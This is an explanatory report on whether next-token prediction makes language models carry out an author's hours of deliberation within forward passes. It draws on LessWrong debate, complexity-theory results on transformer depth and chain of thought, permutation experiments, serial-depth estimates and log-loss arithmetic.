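# Predicting Slowly Written Text in One Forward Pass

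## The argument that prediction must compress deliberation

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In the main stage of training, the network processes trillions of words from books, websites, scientific papers and program code, and at every point in a document it predicts what comes next. People wrote much of this material slowly. A mathematician may spend an afternoon on a proof that fills half a page, and a programmer may run and repair a function twenty times before publishing it. The finished text leaves out the drafts, failed attempts and checks, but the network still has to predict it piece by piece, with the same fixed amount of computation for each piece. Researchers disagree about whether this training pushes a model to do in an instant what the author did over hours, or whether the model can rely on sensible guesses among the options.

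### How next-token training works

A model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, it runs the tokens so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer also uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions in the text. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so predicting a comma takes as many steps as predicting a token in the decisive line of a proof. Each layer needs the output of the one below it, so the steps must happen one after another. The length of such a chain of dependent steps is the serial depth of the computation.

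In *Process vs. Product*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2023) illustrates the training with the words "The capital of France is". The network starts with random connection strengths, so its first output might be "toaster". The training program then adjusts the connections to make "Paris" more likely and every other word less likely, and repeats this trillions of times with different inputs.

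The adjustment follows from a penalty, the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model's loss on a token is 1 bit if it gave the right token a probability of one half, about 10 bits if it gave it a thousandth, and zero if it was certain and right. The losses over a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole document. A training loss has to be smooth, so that a tiny change in the connections produces a tiny change in the score. Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, would be a more natural measure, but a textbook chapter from Manning explains that it can't serve as the training loss because it is not smooth. Log loss also lets a model hedge by spreading probability over several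 candidates without working out which is right.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, regardless of its own earlier predictions. This is called teacher forcing. Even if the model gave "Paris" a probability of only 1%, it still makes its next prediction from "The capital of France is Paris". When a user asks a trained model to write something, each token the model produces is added to the text from which it predicts later tokens. The model can therefore write intermediate steps before its answer and use them to predict the answer, which is called a chain of thought. An answer with no written steps before it is called a direct answer.

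### Yudkowsky's argument

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) disputed the belief that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He argued that a writer can put down whatever comes to mind, while a predictor has to guess what that writer actually put down.

Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,051, 83, 97". The person who made the list picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that has read only "8,051" has to factor it to predict what comes next. For primes of hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. News reports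 and the results sections of scientific papers are milder cases, since events outside the author's head determined the next words.

He also wrote that people crafted much of the text on the internet over hours or days, while GPT-4 has to predict it in "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got", like a person speaking off the cuff. (The 200 was a guess; OpenAI has not published the figure.) His example was a rap battle, which a person can write in an hour. He argued that the loss function favors a model intelligent enough to predict it on the fly.

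Several commenters pointed out that rappers do improvise, which somewhat weakens the example. It holds better for a written verse, because its author may pick the rhyme first and then write the line to fit it, while the model predicts the line from left to right. In the LessWrong thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter offered code as a better example, because models often write a correct program in a single attempt, where a human programmer would go through many rounds of correction. Another replied that models also write plenty of wrong code, and that enthusiasts have published and explained the example given, programs that print their own source, many times. A correct program may therefore show recall as much as fast reasoning. The model also uses one forward pass per token, so even a short program takes hundreds of passes.

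*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a later essay, restates the asymmetry to argue against a human ceiling on what these models can do. LessWrong also lists a May 2026 post, *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, as linking to Yudkowsky's.

People who cite the passage about hours and layers tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The incentive claim: log loss rewards a model for doing the author's work within the pass.
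- The necessity claim: a model cannot reach low loss without doing that work.
- The achievement claim: trained models in fact do it.

The incentive claim nearly follows from the definition of the loss. If working out the next step of a proof lets a model raise the right token's probability from one eighth to one half, the loss on that token falls by 2 bits, and training will strengthen whatever connections produced the reduction.

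The necessity claim depends on how low the loss must be and how many tokens require hidden work. Ward A, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post, observed that the loss weights all text equally. In a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, predicting "capital" after "the" counts as much as naming the country. Newman cites a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once every twenty or thirty words. The remark comes from an interview and is not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, about twenty tokens in a passage of 500 depend on reasoning, and a model can greatly reduce its average loss by improving on the other 480.

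The achievement claim is an empirical claim about particular models, and Yudkowsky limited it. He wrote that GPT "obviously isn't going to" succeed with primes of any significant size.

### How many passes a document gets

The phrase "hours of thought in one forward pass" overstates the compression, because the model runs one pass for each token. If an author spent three hours on a 500-token proof, the model gets 500 passes to predict it, so each pass corresponds to about 22 seconds of the author's work on average.

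Authors spend their time very unevenly, so the average time per token leaves out most of what matters. Suppose that this author needed two and a half hours to find a construction that occupies ten tokens, and wrote the rest in thirty minutes. Those ten tokens then took 15 minutes each, and the other 490 took less than four seconds each. The ten tokens are not equally hard to predict either, since the rest of a clever substitution can often be inferred from its first two or three symbols.

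Each pass also reads the proof so far. By token 300, the proof includes the notation, a lemma and the division into cases, which the author had to find but the model can read. The text therefore serves as a partial scratchpad, like a chain of thought that somebody else wrote. It omits work that the author did not write down, such as the two constructions that failed, the small case tried on scrap paper, and the reason the lemma contains the constant 7/3. When a token depends on such work, the model must compensate for its absence using only its own layers.

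The network itself contributes a chain of dependent steps no longer than its number of layers, however long the document, so the 500 passes don't form one computation 500 times as deep. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts token 301 using the author's token 300, not its own guess at that token. Attention lets later positions use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only results from lower layers. Layer 40 at position 301 can use what layer 39 computed at position 300, but not what layer 90 computed there.

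The extra passes do add breadth, and training makes use of it. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, the gradients (which determine how training changes each connection) flow back through attention, so training shapes the computation at early tokens partly for its usefulness at later ones. A model could in principle begin working out a proof's key construction while it is still processing the statement of the theorem. It may therefore not have to start from nothing at each hard token, though the work done in advance has to fit within the same depth.

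How much the scratchpad helps depends on the order in which things appear on the page. In the entry "8,051, 83, 97", the hard part is predicting 83, because the model can then find 97 by division. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them. Tom Shlomi made a related point on the EA Forum in reply to titotal. Titotal had argued that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play human chess and would lose to a chess engine, even if it modelled the world champion Magnus Carlsen brilliantly. Shlomi answered that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the game records name the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could play above human level when the prompt announces a win for White. Scientific papers also put the outcome first. An abstract, which is usually written last, gives the main result in its fourth sentence, so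 a model reading from the top has to predict that result before it has seen any of the method.

Chain of thought lets a model fill in missing lines, but no author has checked them. A LessWrong commenter worried that errors would accumulate, an argument he credited to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The formula he gave for the probability that all n tokens are right is (1−e)ⁿ, where e is the chance that each token is wrong. With a 1% error rate and 500 tokens, that probability is below 1%. The formula assumes that errors are never corrected, but others in the thread replied that models do correct mistakes in their written reasoning.

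### In order to predict, or by way of predicting

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky on the EA Forum. He agreed that it is best to regard GPT as a predictor, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a person. But he wrote that the loss function doesn't settle whether a model would do its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person will write next, or *via* such predictions, by following the steps a person would take.

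In the first case, the deliberation happens inside the forward passes, and the text shows only the result. In the second, the model has learned to reproduce the steps that people write down, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when a person takes them. Predicting each written step then takes fairly little computation, and no single pass has to contain the whole deliberation.

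Christiano proposed comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with its prediction of a person thinking step by step about the same question. To the extent that the second prediction is better, part of the model's ability comes from imitating people. He expected a mixed result, since models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack and might use it best when answering directly. He thought a very advanced model would gain nothing from the human's steps except "a tiny bit of" additional computation, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so the question remains empirical.

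The comparison is good but confounded, because written steps add forward passes as well as human methods. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can carry out a chain of up to 100,000 dependent steps before it answers, compared with 100 without the reasoning. A gain from chain of thought could therefore come from the human methods or from the added serial depth.

### What the minimum of a loss can tell

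Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. He described a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if training produces a player that wins 33% of the time, we learn nothing interesting about that player from how hard perfect play is.

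Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made the same argument against the rap battle. He wrote that, in principle, what the loss function would "like" a system to do tells you very little about what it will do. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, for example, but the difficulty of succeeding tells you little about human minds. His central concept was boundedness. Brains and GPTs both have limited resources for reducing prediction error, and a sensible bounded predictor would use few of them to reverse a process that takes a lot of computation to reverse. Brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will deliver next, and *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* develops this comparison at length. If prediction can shape systems as different as a brain and a transformer, then knowing the training task is not enough to determine how the trained system works.

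LessWrong users resumed the dispute when they reviewed the site's 2023 posts. In the review comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reviewer agreed that the minimum of a loss is a poor guide to what a particular system achieves, but replied that the post had never relied on it. On this reading, the argument is about the slope of the loss at roughly human ability, and whether the objective still rewards improvement there. The examples of primes and hashes show that it does. The objector accepted this broad conclusion but still rejected the specific comparison between the task and being human. Another commenter said the comparison is true of practically any task, including chess and the digits of pi, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant it this way.

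The answer succeeds, but it defends only the incentive claim. An incentive to keep improving at human level does not guarantee that the next improvement fits into the available layers, or that training will find it before easier gains elsewhere. Encrypted rock paper scissors shows that an incentive can exist and have no effect, because there is nothing to learn without breaking the cipher and so training has no partial success to build on. Proofs do allow partial success, since a model that understands half of an argument can already rule out some candidates for the next line, which lowers its loss.

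McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, account for this gap by treating the training task as a source of hypotheses to test. They use the pressures of next-word prediction over internet text to predict which strategies models will adopt and when these will succeed or fail, then test the models to see which predictions hold.

Two LessWrong users, dxu and habryka, come closer to the achievement claim in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*. Dxu raised the possibility that a model trained on human text would have to reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output. Habryka said he would strongly predict many vastly superhuman capabilities, and named memory for facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code. None of these requires hours of deliberation inside a pass. A model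 can know more and write faster than any author and still be unable to predict the hard line of a proof.

### Product without process

Newman starts from the same fact as Yudkowsky, that the training data consist of finished work, but has the opposite worry. He thinks models will fail to learn the process behind that work at all, because they are trained on books and working code without the editing and debugging that produced them. Adding the next word is only one step in writing a textbook, which also involves going back to the outline, moving a concept forward, looking something up and repairing an earlier example.

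His test case was long multiplication. Schools teach children a procedure and have them practise it, rather than expecting them to infer it from examples such as 3,523 × 5,573 = 19,633,679. GPT-4 failed to produce that product in ten attempts. The example also shows why training on answers alone teaches some digits better than others. Rounding to 3,500 × 5,600 gives the leading digits, 19.6 million, and 3 × 3 gives the final 9. The middle digits require all the partial products and carries, and training on the answer supplies the correct digits but not the steps that produce them.

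This does not contradict the incentive claim. Training can reward a model for doing the author's work even if it is hard to learn from finished text how to do that work, but the reward does not guarantee that training will find a method. Newman considered recording the process as one remedy. Google had trained a programming tool on the sequence of edits that its engineers made, and the tool built up a program from a blank file much as a developer would, starting with a working skeleton and adding features later. Even those records had gaps, because they did not capture what a programmer thought about during a five-minute pause between edits.

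Newman also listed ways he might be wrong. One was that models might learn to work through complex tasks step by step in words, though he doubted this and thought it would probably take special training. Roughly that has since happened. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained further to reason at length in writing before answering. Another was that a future GPT might have seen so many finished works that it could "just blast through" a task such as writing a textbook, using some deep pattern match inside the network. Newman thought this full compression of deliberation was unlikely, because his intuition was that deep issues of computational complexity stand in the way.

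## Theory: what a fixed number of layers can compute

Newman's intuition about computational complexity has a precise counterpart in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources that any solution needs. One of those resources is serial depth. If predicting a token takes more dependent steps than a forward pass contains, no amount of training will let the model work out that token in one pass. Theorists have mapped a good part of this limit, but most of their results concern inputs that grow without end, so applying them to a real model reading a ten-page proof takes some care.

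### One pass as a shallow circuit

The standard tool is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in some bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a method that works for inputs of any length is a family of circuits, one for each length.

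The class TC0 contains the problems that such a family of circuits can solve when depth is constant and size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates allow counting across the whole input in one step. A TC0 circuit for a million tokens may be much wider than one for ten tokens, but its depth must stay under the same fixed limit.

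Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer is in TC0. Within a layer, attention takes a weighted average over positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. Sums, products and quotients of many numbers can all be computed by constant-depth circuits with majority gates, so a whole layer can be too. A longer text adds positions but not layers, so the depth of the full circuit stays constant. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each stored value grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to identify any position in the text but not to store the whole text in one value. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC0.

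A transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, which is why developers can afford to train it on trillions of tokens. This parallel design also limits what a fixed number of layers can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture this parallel will have similar limits.

TC0 contains more than "constant depth" may suggest. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists counting, sorting, and the multiplication and division of long numbers among its members. Newman's 3,523 × 5,573 is therefore not too deep for this kind of network, so GPT-4's failure on it must have another cause, such as the method it learned in training. The problems that probably lie outside TC0 look more like mathematical work, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, or deciding whether a set of if-then rules is consistent when each conclusion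 may trigger another rule.

### Five balls and a list of instructions

The usual test case is a list of permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. For example, suppose five balls start in the row ABCDE. The first instruction swaps the first two balls, giving BACDE. The second moves the last ball to the front, giving EBACD, and the third reverses the row, giving DCABE. If the first two instructions were switched, the row after them would be AEBCD instead of EBACD. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough to find the final row.

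A model that writes out the row after every instruction needs only the previous row and one instruction to compute the next, so the thousandth row takes no more computation than the first. In mathematical terms, the model is writing down the running product of the permutations.

A model that must give the final row directly has to combine all the instructions within its layers. Applying them in order would take one step per instruction, so a list of 1,000 would need more steps than the model has layers. A faster method is to merge neighbouring instructions, so that 1 and 2 become a single rearrangement, as do 3 and 4, with the network computing all these pairs at the same time. A list of 1,024 instructions shrinks to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds one rearrangement remains. The depth required therefore grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Problems that circuits of small gates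 can solve in logarithmic depth form the class NC1.

The depth that merging needs grows logarithmically with the length of the list, so merging with a fixed number of layers fails once the list is long enough. A method with constant depth would avoid this, and nobody has proved that none exists. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this permutation problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth solution would make TC0 and NC1 the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two differ. The claim that one pass cannot multiply an arbitrarily long list of permutations therefore depends on both a theorem about transformers and an unproved conjecture about circuits.

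Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on a conjecture but does need a stricter assumption. If every stored value has a fixed number of bits and the model rounds after each addition, one pass can compute only what circuits in AC0, a class without majority gates, can compute. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. The task becomes easy when the precision grows with the logarithm of the length, because a pass can then count the ones. Li and colleagues left open whether the TC0 limit holds at logarithmic precision when the model rounds at every addition and the values are floating-point numbers, the format that real models use.

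They also trained small transformers on the five-object problem. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20%, which is chance for a question with five possible answers. A written chain gives a model more training targets as well as more depth, so they added a control in which models had to predict the running products but could not read them back. Models with the chain did far better than the control, especially when they had few layers.

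### How written tokens add depth

The construction that Li and colleagues used for their main theorem shows most clearly why writing tokens helps so much. For any circuit with T gates, they build a transformer that simulates it by writing T tokens, one for each gate. At each step, attention fetches the values of the two gates that feed the next one, and the layer's small network computes the result, which the model writes as a token. The next pass receives that token as input at the first layer, so it can use a value that took the full depth to compute and still have every layer available for further computation. The chain of dependent steps can therefore be longer than the number of layers.

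In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that written steps add only slight power, at most, if their number grows with the logarithm of the input length. They could not identify any reasoning problem that so short a chain would make solvable. The proof by Li and colleagues shows why the gain is so small. Ten binary tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 different chains, and a wide circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one.

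A chain of thought about as long as the input does add power. It lets a transformer follow any process that has a fixed number of states and reads its input item by item, such as the row of balls, which has 120 states. With a number of steps polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Both results are for a slightly generalized transformer, and the claim that a single pass cannot do the same rests, again, on conjectures about circuits. Nobody knows whether factoring is in P, so a model may be unable to predict Yudkowsky's list of primes with any feasible chain of thought, and that failure would have little to do with its number of layers.

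Human text can serve as a model's chain of thought wherever it shows the intermediate steps. Each row of balls is easy to predict if the author prints the row after every instruction, but if the author prints only the instructions and the final row, the model must do the whole computation while predicting that row's tokens. Finished text is usually in between. The depth needed to predict a token depends on how many steps, each relying on the one before, the author worked through since the last result they wrote down. This may have little to do with how long the entire text took to write.

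### The ceiling of a task

These theorems concern whether a suitable transformer exists. He and colleagues instead ask what a given trained model can still do when it loses its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow (TC0) circuit can reach on it. A model that runs a constant number of passes is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The definition fixes a depth and a size before the input grows, because a large enough circuit could store every answer for any single input length.

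The paper grades tasks by how much this restriction costs:

- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit also fails on a fixed share of typical inputs.
- It is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

Lists of permutations provide an example of each, depending on which permutations the list may contain. Half of the 120 permutations of five objects are "even", meaning that an even number of swaps produces them. When a list mixes even and odd permutations, a circuit can count the odd ones to determine whether the final rearrangement is even or odd, which leaves 60 candidates instead of 120. When a list contains only even permutations, counting the odd ones doesn't narrow the candidates.

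| Instructions in the list | Ceiling | Degree | Accuracy of small models without a chain, 128 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a dial with 60 positions | 1 | Not serial | 1 |
| Elements of A4 × Z5, a group of 60 in which order matters | 1 | Not serial | 1/4 |
| Even permutations, nearly always with at most three that change anything | Almost 1 | Inherently serial | No test |
| All 120 permutations | 1/60 | Average-case serial | 1/60 |
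| Even permutations, all equally likely | 1/60 | Maximally serial | 1/60 |

The last two ceilings depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The third row may be the most instructive for human text. Its problem is still just as hard in the worst case, but a shallow circuit can solve almost every list it is given by picking out the few instructions that matter. We can learn little from worst-case theorems about how often a real author's next line is a hard instance.

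Three theorems follow from the definition, regardless of how the model was trained. The *necessity* theorem applies when an experimenter replaces the model's chain with something unrelated to its content, such as filler or a copy of the question. The only computation between the input and the answer is then a shallow substitution and one pass, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

*Depth* shows that no shallow circuit can write chains like those of a model that beats the ceiling. Combining such a circuit with the final pass would give a shallow method that beats the ceiling, which is a contradiction. Close imitation is also ruled out, because a shallow circuit's error must be at least as large as the model's advantage over the ceiling. The same is true of a model that repeats its layers a constant number of times. A transformer can still write such a chain one token at a time, using one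 pass per token.

*Locality* states that a shallow circuit can read the answer from a completed chain, because the model itself does so in one pass. A predictor that reaches the last line of a fully worked calculation can likewise read the answer from the preceding lines.

#### Small transformers

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on lists of up to 256 instructions. On even permutations, models that wrote out a chain of running products were right every time at lengths up to 128. When the chain was erased, their accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 0.709 to 0.804 with them and 0.014 to 0.019 without them at 32 instructions.

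Other models had to answer without writing anything, but received the correct running product as a training target at every position. Two-layer models followed the list for about 8 instructions, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. Longer lists did not increase these numbers. One pass thus did a limited amount of serial work, which increased with the number of layers.

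However, the limits these models reached are partly due to training. Merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, with one round per layer, would let models with two, four and eight layers handle 4, 16 and 256 instructions. The two- and four-layer models did better than that, and the eight-layer model did worse. By the same arithmetic, 64 layers would be enough for 2⁶⁴ instructions, far more than any text contains. The theory therefore doesn't rule out that a model as deep as today's could answer the permutation problem directly at any length that occurs in practice.

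Other results in the paper also suggest that training is part of the difficulty. On the A4 × Z5 lists, where a shallow circuit could get every answer right, the models without a chain learned to narrow the answer to four candidates and then guessed. Models trained with only the final answer as a target learned nothing on any of the four groups, even with eight instructions on the 60-position dial. That setting resembles finished text from which the author has removed the working.

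In another experiment, four-layer models wrote either all or only some of the running products. Those that wrote every product reached an accuracy of 1, and the rest did no better than guessing, even when they skipped only every second product. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a useful chain must grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the list also grows with the input. Each step of that shorter chain combines only two new instructions, and four-layer models with full supervision could follow about 30. The models therefore had enough layers for the computation, but training failed to find it when every second product was left out.

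#### Open reasoning models

The same paper tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the permutation problem, presented as turning an object. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model got 62% right on four instructions and 29% on eight. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. Four instructions need only two rounds of merging, so these models did not fail for lack of layers. Their accuracy also fell to chance on the two groups with a ceiling of 1, and the paper reports that the experimenters had expected little or no drop there. The Qwen3 result shows how much these models depend on their chains, but not what they could compute in one pass.

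The tests on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems, need the same caution, because nobody knows the ceiling of either. He and colleagues let three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Qwen3-32B finish their reasoning, changed it, and then forced an immediate answer. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60 across the four models, to between 0.13 and 0.33, with the largest model scoring highest. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME problems and by 0.69 on those from 2025.

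A model trained to reason in writing may be bad at answering without it, so these drops don't establish how much of the benchmark is serial. The remaining accuracy is more informative, because it shows that the model could solve at least those problems with almost no written work. Training for direct answers might raise that accuracy. The tests of trained models later in this report address how well models do when they must answer directly.

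Qwen3-32B had intermediate accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems when its reasoning was cut short. It scored 0.133, 0.333 and 0.600 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning kept, and the kept part already contained the correct answer in 15.8%, 38.3% and 68.3% of cases. Accuracy was slightly below these percentages, so there is no sign that the final pass completed much unfinished work.

Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, since the model only had to find the sentence that gave the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, to zero on AIME and 0.333 on MATH-500, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. The main text attributes this drop to the serial work of putting tokens back in order. However, an appendix describes two transformers that write identical chains, and after a token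 shuffle one still answers perfectly while the other does little better than guessing. A drop after shuffling may therefore reflect only how a model reads scrambled text. The same effects of shuffling appeared in 19 Qwen3 checkpoints after further reinforcement learning, even where the reward was random.

### Numbers for real models

Merrill and Sabharwal state that TC0 results apply only to large enough inputs and leave open what a practical model can do with short ones. Describing the limits of real systems requires a count of steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) provides such a count. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer, those points are its tokens.

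The researchers break a network down into elementary operations. Multiplying two numbers or applying a simple function to one number takes one step. Longer sums are added in pairs, and each round of pairs counts as one step, so summing 4,096 numbers takes 12. By this count, one pass of Google's Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490 steps, and the 27B version at most 11,662, both at the longest input they accept. Doubling the text length adds only 8 steps to the smaller model and 20 to the larger. A 28-layer design that the researchers also measured came to 4,096 steps, or about 146 per layer.

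These are upper bounds because each gives the depth of one circuit that does what the network does, and a shallower circuit may exist. They also don't show whether a trained network uses the available steps. They can only rule out computations. If a token requires 50,000 dependent steps of this kind, neither model can compute it in one pass.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit without relying on unproved conjectures. The task is a chain of lookups through several tables in the prompt, where the entry found in one table determines where to look in the next. A transformer with L layers must be enormously wide to follow L such lookups over a long prompt, while L + 1 layers can do it at modest width. A single layer is enough if the model may write down each result.

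The proof depends on the order of the prompt, in which the table needed last comes first and the starting point comes near the end. Since each position can attend only to earlier ones, the model has to process most of the tables without information about which entries will matter. A similar difficulty arises when a model has to predict the result given in an abstract.

The theorem applies when H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the bits per number, n the length of the prompt and L the number of layers. The exponent shrinks so fast with depth that the condition never holds in practice. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that the prompt would need about 10^(10^34) tokens for the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B and about 10^(10^78) for the 64-layer 32B model. Even with two layers, a model as wide as the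 smaller one would need a prompt of about 10^1218 tokens. Chen and colleagues proved without relying on any conjecture that written steps can help in principle, but their bound doesn't rule out anything a real model might do with a real document.

### An hour of thought in serial steps

A model's opaque serial depth can be compared with the number of serial steps a person takes while writing the text. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognize a picture in a few hundred. Recognition can therefore involve only about a hundred steps in a row, a limit that became known as the 100-step rule. At roughly 100 serial steps a second, an hour of thought contains about 360,000 steps.

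Taken at face value, that is about 31 times the bound for Gemma 3 27B and 80 times the bound for the 1B model. One pass of the larger model would correspond to just under two minutes of thought. An author who spent two and a half hours finding a construction would have had 900,000 steps, equivalent to 77 such passes.

However, this comparison uses mismatched units. A neuron combining thousands of inputs counts as one step under the rule, but a unit that weighs 8,192 inputs, adds them up and applies a threshold takes 15 steps under the counting method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If each neuron step counts as 15, an hour of thought comes to 5.4 million steps, and a pass of Gemma 3 27B falls to about eight seconds of thought. This conversion is crude because a neuron is not a sum followed by a threshold and the Gemma figures are only upper bounds. Still, both estimates put one pass at seconds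 or minutes of uninterrupted serial thinking, well short of an hour.

That doesn't settle the matter, because much deliberation probably isn't one long chain in which every step needs the one before. A mathematician may spend forty minutes trying to remember a lemma that a model has stored in its weights and can retrieve within a few layers. She may test ten constructions one after another because she can hold only one in mind, although none depends on the others. A wide network could in principle test all ten in parallel, so the nine failures would not add to the depth required. Even work that looks sequential can sometimes be done in fewer layers than it has steps, as the merging of permutations shows.

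The relevant depth is that of the shallowest method for predicting the line, and nobody has measured it for a typical proof. The time an author spent is a poor guide to it. For example, a construction may take an afternoon to find but only one line to check. A network with room for all the plausible candidates could then find it with little depth by checking them in parallel, though this fails if there are billions of candidates. Repairing a function twenty times is different, because each error message determines what the next edit has to fix.

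## Theory: what log loss pays for solving a hard step

A network may have enough layers to work out the next line of a proof and still never learn to do so, because training strengthens a computation only to the extent that it lowers the loss. The reduction in loss from solving a hard step is easy to calculate. It is large at the hard token and tiny when averaged over a document.

### The price of a hedge

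Developers usually report loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss on a fair coin flip is 1 bit, or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

Suppose a proof has reached a point where eight next steps look equally likely, and each begins with a different token. A model that gives each token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08 nats, whichever step the author took. A model that works out the right step and gives its token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. One that narrows the eight steps to two equally likely candidates, including the right one, has a loss of 0.69 nats, which is 1.39 lower than with all eight. Each halving of the candidates lowers the loss by the same 0.69 nats, so a model can reduce its loss without fully working out the step.

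Over a 500-token proof, the 2.08 nats come to about 0.004 nats per token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 50% at each of the other 499 positions, raising that to 50.2% would also lower the total loss by about 2 nats.

Guessing a step is worse than hedging. A model that picks one of the eight at random and gives it 93%, with 1% for each of the others, is right one time in eight and has an average loss of 4.04 nats, nearly twice the loss from hedging. An imperfect method of finding the step does help if the model's confidence matches the method's reliability. The average loss falls to 1.67 nats if the method is right half the time, and to 0.52 if it is right nine times in ten.

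### Where the cost falls

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the losses on the tokens of a step add up to the loss on the whole step. Suppose each of the eight candidates is a construction that takes ten tokens to write. A model that gives each construction a probability of 1/8 has a total loss of 2.08 nats on the one the author chose. If each construction starts with a different token, the loss falls almost entirely on that token, because it identifies the construction. If all eight begin with "Let g(x) =", the loss moves to the first symbol where they differ. If that symbol only separates them into two groups of four, the loss there is 0.69 nats, and the rest falls on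 later symbols.

Teacher forcing therefore gives the model the insight right after the model incurs the loss for failing to predict it. A model that can't find the construction may still average a loss of only 0.21 nats per token over the ten tokens that state it. The path-star puzzle, in which only the first move out of a hub is hard, has the same structure.

The later tokens are easy only if the model can work out the rest of the answer from its beginning. This isn't always possible with long answers to cryptographic problems. Yudkowsky's hashes, for example, come from one-way functions. *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2019) considers texts that give the output of such a function followed by the input. Anyone can check a complete input by running the function forward. But an efficient predictor that reads the input in short blocks still can't predict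 it as well as its true randomness would allow, and the extra loss is spread over the blocks.

### Free choices and unfinished computations

A perfect solver cannot always bring the loss to zero. If three of the eight steps lead to a valid proof and the author was equally likely to take any of them, the solver's loss is still ln 3, or 1.10 nats, only 0.98 nats less than from hedging evenly across all eight. With m equally likely valid steps among the eight, solving reduces the loss by ln(8/m).

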